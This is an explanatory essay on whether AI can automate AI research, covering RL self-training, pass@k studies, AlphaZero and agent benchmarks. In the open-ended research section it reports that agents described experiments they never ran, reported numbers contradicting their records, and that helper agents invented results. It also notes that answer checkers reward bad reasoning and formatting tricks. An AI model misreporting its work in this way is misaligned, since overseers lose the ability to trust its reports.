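The main obstacle to developing the Transformer was coming up with the design. If somebody had proposed it to an automated system, a test using little compute would probably have been enough to show its advantage. In Gundlach and colleagues' smallest comparisons, it already needed about an eighth as much compute as an LSTM. However, other work cited by Ho and colleagues found that older networks can be more efficient at small scales, so the result might have depended on the test.

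### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, arose without a new architecture. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2020 that GPT-3 could do this for many tasks without any change to its weights, and that larger models were better at it. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, and its design was very similar to GPT-2's, but it had over a hundred times as many parameters.

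An automated system that cared only about prediction error would therefore have produced this ability without looking for it, as long as it could afford a large enough training run. A system limited to small models would have seen only faint signs of it. This is the best historical case for the view that small steps are enough, since a different way of learning emerged from doing more of the same. (What the model learns this way disappears when the prompt does, so it falls short of the lasting learning that many researchers want.)

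Faster research could have brought in-context learning forward only by reducing the compute it required, to make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose the ability needed a hundred times GPT-2's training compute. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, they would take a little over four years to close that gap on the same chips. Research that moved five times as fast would take about ten months. At the 1.5-fold annual gain seen in small models, closing the gap would take more than eleven years, or more than two with the fivefold speedup. How much sooner the ability could have arrived therefore depends largely on whether methods keep improving when training runs stay the same size.

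### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, would have needed to match it. The estimate was about nine times as much on a set of very hard science questions, and around ten times as much across several tests and models. That may exceed the gain from the Transformer on the same benchmarks, though the estimates range from 1 to 100. Results from Claude models suggest that about half of the gain came from the new training and half from letting the model think for longer. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed almost no improvement.

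The experiments were cheap by the industry's standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on this stage was enough for huge gains (quoted in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*). Answers to mathematics problems are also easy to check. An automated system in 2024 might well have found the method, especially since reinforcement learning was an old idea and researchers already knew that models did better when they wrote out their reasoning.

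The same system would probably have failed in 2019. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has less than a 1% chance of containing a correct answer. If it succeeds 5% of the time, the chance is 96%. Millidge thinks reinforcement learning began to work partly because better data had made the underlying models good enough to earn some reward. Epoch AI similarly suggests that reasoning training would have been wasted on a model like GPT-2. An automated laboratory that tried such training in 2019 would have had good reason to give up, and would have had to try again a few years later.

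The idea behind reasoning models depended on years of smaller improvements, but once it worked, progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier models and compared how well each predicted the later ones. The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit used one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

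That change in slope is at least as large as the doubling METR found at Anthropic two years later, and coding agents can't explain it. A single change in training can apparently speed up progress as much as extensive automation. Epoch AI can't fully separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer thinking, because companies introduced both within a few months of each other.

The acceleration may also be narrow. The three measures that showed it focus mostly on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning can use many checkable answers. WeirdML, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using those it already has.

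### Ideas that needed scale

Gundlach and colleagues take their results to mean that progress comes in bursts, with rare changes of architecture separated by long periods of refinement. They suggest that if a decade of small improvements adds up to less than a tenfold gain, future progress may also depend on finding new architectures. If this is right, an automated laboratory that only refines what exists would use up most of its gains fairly soon. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay by a self-described non-expert, similarly estimates that changes to the core learning method since 2018, apart from data and the Transformer itself, have probably produced less than a tenfold gain.

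But these figures leave out much of the purpose of the small improvements. Patel and Han argue that work on models mattered mainly because it made larger training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and chips can spend most of their time waiting for data. Researchers fixed these problems one by one. The fixes show little benefit in tests on a tiny model, which would have trained well enough without them. But without them, developers might never have reached the scale at which using the Transformer was equivalent to having hundreds of times more compute.

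Dividing the credit between the rare ideas and the small improvements is misleading, because each made the other more valuable. The Chinchilla correction doesn't fit clearly into either group. It changed only the balance between model size and data, which sounds like routine tuning, but it contributed more than all the smaller changes combined. The earlier rule was wrong partly because researchers had derived it from models that were too small, and an automated system with the same budget could easily have made the same mistake.

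Forethought points out that scale also makes good ideas easier to recognise. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might now beat an LSTM by a factor of a hundred, and noticing this would take little research judgement. An automated laboratory with a growing supply of chips could make up for weak judgement by trying many unusual designs in large tests. With a fixed supply, the laboratory would have to recognise the next design as important as the Transformer while it was only slightly better than existing designs, or still worse.

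## Can a model trained on its own output learn to do what it could not do before?

Researchers can test on a small scale whether self-improvement adds abilities or only makes existing ones easier to use. They let a model attempt problems, train it on its own attempts, and compare it with the model they started from. The architecture stays the same, and the comparison doesn't require guessing what human-led research would have produced.

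### How a model learns from its own attempts

The best-studied method is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model writes several answers to each problem, often 8 or 16, and a program scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. In GRPO, a popular version, an answer's weight is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

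In self-play, the model also supplies its own opponent or problems. R-Zero, for example, trains one model to set problems and another to solve them. Other methods use no outside checker and reward the answers that the model gives most often or most confidently. In all of these methods, the training text comes from the model, so it isn't obvious how they could teach it anything new.

### One attempt against many

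The standard measure for this question is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is then 1%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%. If training raises the success rate to 60%, pass@1 rises sixtyfold, while pass@256 only rises from 92% to almost 100%. The model has become far more reliable at a problem it could already solve. If training instead raises the success rate from zero to 1%, pass@1 rises by only one percentage point, but pass@256 rises from zero to 92%. Researchers therefore look for new abilities by measuring pass@k at large values of k.

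*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in this way. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of mathematics problems, and a few other models on programming and on problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128.

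In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, the original model could solve nearly every problem the trained model could. Yue and colleagues, whose paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, concluded that current training helps a model find solutions it could already produce but does not give it new ways of reasoning. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k well above the original model's.

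Lucky guesses could favor the original models in this comparison, because their answers vary more. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing almost never produces a program that passes every test.

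### Longer and better-aimed training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) tried longer training in 2025 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using several techniques to keep the model exploring. ProRL reported that the model learned to solve some puzzles on which the original did poorly.

Four of ProRL's eight authors also worked on *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which later gave the ProRL models and the original up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the original never solved, but failed on 175 that the original did solve. Both solved another 2,388. Some of these gains and losses must be luck, since a model may or may not find a very rare solution in a given test, but luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

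On hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the original model also reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the first ProRL model still beat the original at the largest number of attempts tried. Long training therefore added some abilities but caused a larger loss of others.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) links the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 1. More training on the problem can't raise that figure, but it does concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often, which can make it lose rare solutions to other problems. In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained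 on the same problems 20 times. Between the fifth round and the last, its average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also followed the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the total didn't show these gains because the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would learn nothing from such problems, but this method penalises every wrong answer directly, which leaves more probability for approaches the model hasn't tried.

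The improvement was modest. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On three other benchmarks, it roughly matched the original model.

According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the losses should fall mainly on problems the model solves only occasionally. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, a batch of eight attempts contains no right answer about 92% of the time. Training may then commit the model to a wrong approach before a right one appears.

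Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) added a teacher to reinforcement learning in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they selected 20 problems that the model could barely solve or just failed to solve, had the teacher supply worked solutions, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the original models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The teacher supplied only about 60 worked solutions per model, but the missing ideas still came from the teacher.

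### New combinations and new methods

The clearest example of a model learning something it could not do before comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots, into a programming language that no model had seen. A 4-billion-parameter model failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 on each of 100 test problems, so its average success rate was very probably below about 0.02%.

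When Sun and colleagues rewarded a model only for complete solutions, it did not improve. They then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This soon stopped helping, but by then the model could occasionally produce a complete solution. They went back to rewarding only complete solutions, and for about 450 training steps the model still succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The model had no human solutions to copy, but the test cases gave it more information than a simple pass or fail.

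Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can extend and combine methods more easily than it can invent them. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught small models to do arithmetic with made-up symbols, working either forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at about 50% to 60% on longer problems. Models that had learned both reached at least 95%, mainly because reinforcement learning taught them which method suited which problem. None of the models developed a third method.

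Models seem to need practice at combining skills before they can do it. In *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier benchmark by Sun and others, models that had learned two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems during training, and accuracy on three-part problems rose from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Because these figures are averages over eight attempts, they don't show that the longer problems had been out of reach before training. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora found that models trained to combine numbers into a target also learned to handle more numbers and to write expressions with structures they had not seen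 in training.

The starting model also affects what reinforcement learning can add. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a controlled study, found that models applied their reasoning to unusual contexts only if pretraining had included at least a few examples of those contexts. Reinforcement learning may have more to add where pretraining leaves larger gaps. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that models working with images learned spatial skills on tasks where the original model found no valid solutions at any number of attempts, and that these skills carried over to other kinds of map.

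The word "sharpening" can also mislead. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. The researchers had the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens (words or parts of words). This changed only about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%.

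However, making the original model's most likely choices even more likely brought no gain on these problems. Training had changed a few choices, and the original model could mostly continue from there. That fits neither a wholly new way of reasoning nor a simple increase in the probability of choices that were already likely.

By late 2026, the evidence supports Yue and colleagues' account of what ordinary training mostly does, but not the stronger claim that the original model sets a fixed limit. None of these experiments showed a language model inventing a fundamentally new method from pass-or-fail marks alone. The models all had at most about 32 billion parameters, so frontier models, which are trained with far more reinforcement learning, could behave differently.

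### When a rare success counts as a new ability

The claim that a solution was "already in the model" means something only if it comes with a limit on the number of attempts. As Wu and colleagues note, a language model gives every permitted text some probability above zero, including a correct solution to any problem that has one short enough to write. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing words at random would succeed with an astronomically large number of attempts.

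*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how small improvements can take a problem across such a limit when every step of the solution has to succeed. In its example, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.3^5 ≈ 0.24% of the time, and improving each step to 70% raises this to about 17%. They treat the 0.24% success rate as an inability, but at that rate 128 attempts would include at least one success about 27% of the time.

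In a longer chain of 20 steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from one in 29 billion to about one in 1,250. At one cent per attempt, the expected cost of a solution falls from about $290 million to about $13. This is a new ability if we judge a system by what it can do within a practical budget, even though the model could already do every step.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea by training models only on single operations in four unfamiliar algebraic systems. The models got better at chains of two to five operations, and their accuracy on a chain closely followed the product of their accuracies on its steps. However, they got worse at some individual problems.

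The opposite reading is plausible because a training run can reward only the answers it samples. A run that makes eight attempts at a problem on each of 20 passes makes 160 attempts. If it finds a right answer early on, the original model could probably have produced one with a similar amount of compute. In such cases, training only reduces the compute needed to succeed. A model can learn to solve problems that were truly out of reach only indirectly, through practice on easier problems or through partial credit.

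But pass@k can also overstate the original model's ability, because it counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, even when nobody can tell which one. If a model is right 1% of the time and nobody can check its work, 256 attempts produce two or three right answers among more than 250 wrong ones. Raising its accuracy to 60% gives it a usable ability it lacked, although pass@256 hardly changes.

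### Why self-play worked for AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go without any human games and became stronger than any person. It began by playing almost at random. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so random play would produce a particular sequence of 40 moves about once in 10^59 tries. Random play could still eventually produce any legal game, so if a system can already do everything it might eventually produce, AlphaZero learned nothing.

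AlphaZero's neural network suggested moves and estimated which side was winning. A search program then looked ahead from those moves and usually chose a better one than the network would have chosen alone. The network was trained to imitate the search, so it learned from play that was usually somewhat better than its own. It was also trained to predict the result of the game. The improved network then made the next search stronger.

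Playing against itself also gave AlphaZero an opponent of the right strength, so it avoided the long run of failures that leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. Most importantly, the rules of the game determined every result correctly and with almost no computation, even when its play went far beyond what people understood.

A language model can follow part of this recipe. It often gives better answers when it thinks for longer or makes many attempts, so a developer can train it to produce those answers directly. But a person or program has to identify which answers are better. According to *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), tasks in ordinary language often lack a reliable automatic check. SPICE, a self-play method for language models, draws its material from collections of documents, so it still depends on what people have written.

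### What the feedback can recognise

Self-training depends heavily on the outside judge, and can reinforce errors when the model's own opinion replaces it. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Training that rewards the most common answer will make the wrong one even more common. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that such rewards reinforce whatever the model already tends to produce, and that early gains are followed by collapse.

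A self-training loop can add only what its source of feedback can recognise. It can still go beyond existing knowledge, since a proof checker can verify a proof that nobody has found before. But a checker that looks only at final answers also rewards bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. Of the six hardest AIME problems that Yue and colleagues' trained model solved, only four had at least one sound solution. Chen and colleagues found that scores rose when they accepted the right answer anywhere it appeared in the required format, so some apparent gains in reasoning may come from learning to present answers the way the checker requires.

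### When the loop can change its own conditions

Most of these experiments fixed the architecture, the training problems and the feedback in advance, but an automated laboratory could change all of them. Human researchers introduced the partial credit in Manufactoria, the focus on unsolved problems and the 60 worked solutions, and these changes to the training procedure expanded what the models could solve. AI agents could try many such changes and measure pass@256 after each one. They could also train a larger model or collect different data, and then the original model's limits would no longer apply.

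But a frontier laboratory has no stronger model whose outputs it can train on. It has to get better outputs from its own best model by giving it more time, better tools or more attempts, and this works only where the laboratory can tell which results are better.

The laboratory's choice of designs depends on feedback too. Agents could write a new test, even for an ability that no current model has. To find out whether the test measures something useful, they would need evidence from outside the models, such as human judgement, physical experiments, or how well software works for its users.

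## Can AI agents do the open-ended part of AI research?

An automated laboratory would have to decide what to try as well as carry it out. Researchers have tested AI agents on problems that leave different amounts of the deciding to the agent. In the most restricted tests, people set the goal and a program scores every attempt. In the most open ones, the agent gets only a question and has to decide what would count as an answer.

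### When people set the goal

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

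A real training run would not speed up 52-fold, because engineers have usually already removed most of the obvious waste from the code behind a frontier model. The test is better evidence of how quickly models have improved at this kind of work and how far they now surpass people at it.

The gains are smaller on code that a company already relies on. In 2025, Google's AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23%. It also found a way to schedule jobs that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, according to *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026). By Amdahl's law, if that piece of training code took up 5% of the training time, the speedup would shorten training by a little under 1%.

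### Why the gains flatten

Cunningham and Shetty compare an optimisation problem to an apple tree. Agents are like robots that pick apples quickly and cheaply but reach only the lower branches, while people can reach the whole tree. Let λ be the share of apples within the robots' reach, x_H and x_A the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which they find apples. The share of apples left on the tree is then

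λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H).

The first term covers the low apples, which both people and robots can pick. Only people can reduce the second.

Suppose agents can find only 30% of the possible improvements, however much a company spends on them, but find those five times as fast as people do for the same money. On a budget that lets people find 10% of all the improvements, agents would find about 12%. On twice that budget, people would find 19% and agents slightly more. On four times the original budget, people would find 34% and agents only 26%.

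METR calls the budget at which people overtake an agent its expenditure horizon. In METR's July 2026 test on NanoGPT, the horizon was about $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. The older models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people could make training 1% faster for $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to about $120. The agents' total gains don't depend on that assumption, and they were small, at about 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5.

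Unlike growth models in which AI multiplies researchers' output, this model predicts that a new agent produces a sudden gain and progress then returns to the human rate. These gains may be hard to see because companies release new AI models often, people's discoveries give agents new things to refine, and AI also helps people with their own work.

Each new generation of agents may also be able to find harder improvements. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, self-improvement sustains itself if doubling an agent's time horizon lets it find enough improvements to more than double the time horizon of the next generation. Whether this happens depends on how many fairly simple improvements remain undiscovered. If new agents could not find harder improvements than their predecessors, they would make the easy ones ever faster and leave the rest to people, much as the speed-only argument predicts.

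### When the agent chooses the experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to measure one part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and learn from their results. The model being tested proposes each experiment, and the same separate coding agent always carries it out, so better programming gives a model no advantage. The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data and making a model resist hostile prompts, and each attempt can use up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip.

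Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and budget, but without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model is twice as efficient. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

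Models' final scores show no such acceleration. Measured as a share of the expert's improvement over a weak starting solution, they have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Efficiency can grow faster than final scores because the last improvements on a task tend to be small. If an expert's score rises from 95 to 100 in the last 20 hours, a model that reaches 100 in half the expert's time is twice as efficient but may finish at 103. TasteVal therefore gives better evidence that AI is speeding up research than that it is taking research further, though eight tasks are too few to rule out an acceleration in final scores as well.

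The experts still judged evidence better in some ways. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance.

Models may also do worse when they don't know how they will be scored. Jaffe and Sherburn made harder versions of four tasks in which the model knew there was a hidden score but not how it worked. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the human baseline, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts never tried the harder versions, so they might have done worse too.

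Both models responded by writing their own tests. Opus 5.0 often built them from public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data as a test, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. An automated laboratory would need the same skill at writing tests to look for an ability that no existing benchmark measures.

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the earlier runs. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. Prediction is improving much more slowly than efficiency, which suggests that models are getting more out of experiments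 without yet predicting their results very well.

Better taste could still make the self-improvement loop much stronger. Cunningham and colleagues left taste out when they estimated how much each ECI point adds to research effort. On TasteVal's trend, one more point makes experimental compute go about 15% further. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that in a fully automated laboratory, this would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration over most of Cunningham and colleagues' range of estimates. If a third of research spending still went to people, it would be enough only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these extrapolations naive because they rely on taste improving as quickly in frontier research as on small tasks that a program can score.

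Anthropic has tested models on individual decisions from its own research. It picked 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher working with Claude had set off in an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, made the better choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

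The researchers had chosen badly at all of these moments. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If 64% and 20% are typical, a model would make the better choice more than half the time only if researchers chose badly at more than about two thirds of such moments (0.68 × 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.20 ≈ 0.50). That seems unlikely for experienced researchers. Models could still be useful as a second opinion, but somebody would have to recognise when to follow their suggestions.

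### When the question is open

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied how a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Progress meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

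Anthropic calls the project open-ended because the agents proposed the hypotheses, shared findings with one another and designed every experiment, though it acknowledges that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Kirgis and colleagues instead group it with tasks that a program can verify, because an automatic check scored the agents' methods by how well the resulting model performed. The distinction matters because agents that spend 800 hours trying to raise one score have many chances to find methods that suit only that test. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

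Models have done worse on other recent tests that leave more decisions to the agent. FrontierML, a benchmark from Synthetic Sciences, gives agents 12 hours and access to H100 chips, but they must develop their own experiments and measures of progress. All five models evaluated fell below the target on its 25 machine-learning challenges, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026). In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) interprets early results from InnovationEval, a separate Epoch AI test, to mean that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

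Kirgis and colleagues replaced the automatic score with human review. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the work as if reviewing it for a conference. The first two papers were NeurIPS submissions, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the character of the tabular data given to a model has changed. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and additional money for experiments.

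The authors scored the agent's papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One author called the choice of methods "bizarre", and the other objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signals existed after trying a few that failed.

The agent failed even though the researchers found its first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. Its paper got better marks for originality than overall. But the agent tested those hypotheses on small datasets that it had made up or picked by hand, and it gave up its most ambitious aims within about ten hours. On the persona question, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It then kept narrowing its claims when results were disappointing, and never started over.

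The agent also got good criticism from a second AI agent, which reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance. Many of the reviewer's objections matched the authors', but the first agent mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train AI agents to do better research, much as they now use proof checkers and test suites. These two trials don't show whether AI reviewers can make that distinction, because both papers deserved rejection. The reviewer may have recognised bad work, or it may reject everything.

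Before the trials, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators to predict the results. Nearly all who answered the engineering question expected the agent to get stuck in errors it could not fix, but it ran hundreds of experiments and solved almost every technical problem itself. The collaborators were more optimistic about the research, and their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

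Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, they had already answered the questions in their own way, and some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Two thirds of the collaborators thought limitations in the agent's software might explain a failure. To check this, the team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. That agent did better in finding a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again produced an underpowered study with no new contribution. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models.

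A different way of organising the agents has worked much better on a related test. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes Station, a system in which six agents built on different models choose their own directions and publish papers for one another to read. A supervising agent makes each agent stay with its direction for a minimum period. The agents must also stop regularly to consider whether human researchers would find their work important. These rules address the early retreat that Kirgis and colleagues observed.

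Du and Chung gave AI agents the main questions from three papers that the ICLR machine-learning conference had selected for talks. They hid the papers' findings, switched off internet access, and counted how many of the findings the agents rediscovered. Station recovered 62.7% on average, Codex's multi-agent mode 15.4%, and versions of a system called AI Scientist-v2 14.4% to 20.6%. The models may have seen one of the papers, which dates from 2025, in training, but the other systems used the same models, so memory alone can't explain Station's lead.

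The supervisor and the pauses for reflection account for only part of that lead. When Du and Chung removed both for one of the three questions, recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, but that was still about three times the best result from the other systems. Letting several agents pursue different directions seems to have helped a great deal by itself.

Station did worst, at 41.9%, on the question that required agents to train their own networks before studying them. The agents tended to focus on improving the networks' memory instead of explaining how it worked. Du and Chung compare this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Agents also spent much of their effort on directions human researchers would find unpromising, and often missed findings that required building one discovery on another.

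Station's results are consistent with the shadow evaluations. People supplied the questions and experimental setups, and the score counts how many known findings appear in a long report. An agent could recover two thirds of a paper's findings and still write a report that the paper's authors would reject. But Station shows that some of the weaknesses Kirgis and colleagues found depend on how people organise the agents, so better organisation could reduce them without a new model.

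Whether AI agents can choose good research questions is harder to test, and most of the evidence comes from other fields. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), a paper in political economy, found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions. If AI research is similar, a laboratory could let AI agents design its experiments well before it could let them set its research agenda.

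Open-ended work also makes it easier for agents to report research they haven't done. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine agents on unpublished ideas for follow-up studies, mostly in the natural sciences, from scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its records. Kirgis and colleagues saw much less of this in their trials, where the lead agent had instructions to double-check its helpers' results. It caught all five cases in which a helper had invented or misrepresented something.

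### What agents have and have not found

The public effort to speed up NanoGPT training allows a fairly direct comparison of human and AI discoveries. People contributed Muon, a new training algorithm that cut training time by 21% and later helped to train a model with a trillion parameters. They also borrowed a pattern of connections from computer vision, which cut training time by a further 8%, and invented a new form of attention. Many of the other speed records set by people only used known techniques.

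In METR's test, the agents' best contributions were a more efficient way to load data and a better split of training time between stages. The project's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to adopt, but considered most to be changes to settings that would be less useful for other models. The agents started from code that people had already improved many times, so fewer large gains were left to find.

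Jaffe and Sherburn looked for novelty more systematically. They had an AI model with web access compare 540 of the models' final TasteVal submissions with the published literature. Some submissions tuned a known recipe, some combined known components, and a few changed how a component worked. None contained a component new to the literature. About 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs, including failed ones, didn't contain one either. Runs that used compute more efficiently generally relied more on new combinations and modified components.

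The human experts' submissions contained no new components either. About 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% modified a known component. TasteVal therefore can't show that people are more inventive than models. With 40 hours on one chip, combining known methods is probably the sensible strategy for both. Some tasks may leave little room for anything else. For example, the sample task that Jaffe and Sherburn published fixes both the architecture and the training script.

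New components might also be too rare to appear in the sample. If one submission in a thousand contained a new component, a set of 540 would contain none about 58% of the time. The additional experiments make such a rate less likely, but they came from runs aimed at raising a score. A researcher looking for a new learning method would probably run different experiments.

Station's agents have produced something closer to a new finding about existing models. In one of two tasks without a known answer, they studied subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated training data. Some of their results matched those in papers that people published after the agents' training data ended. The agents also proposed a new explanation for why the transfer sometimes fails, and a method for restoring it.

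None of the agents in these tests found a successor to the Transformer or a way for models to keep learning from a few examples, but few of the tests gave them the freedom and compute to look for either. These results are therefore weak evidence about what a well-equipped automated laboratory could find. They also give little support to the claim that agents can already make such discoveries.

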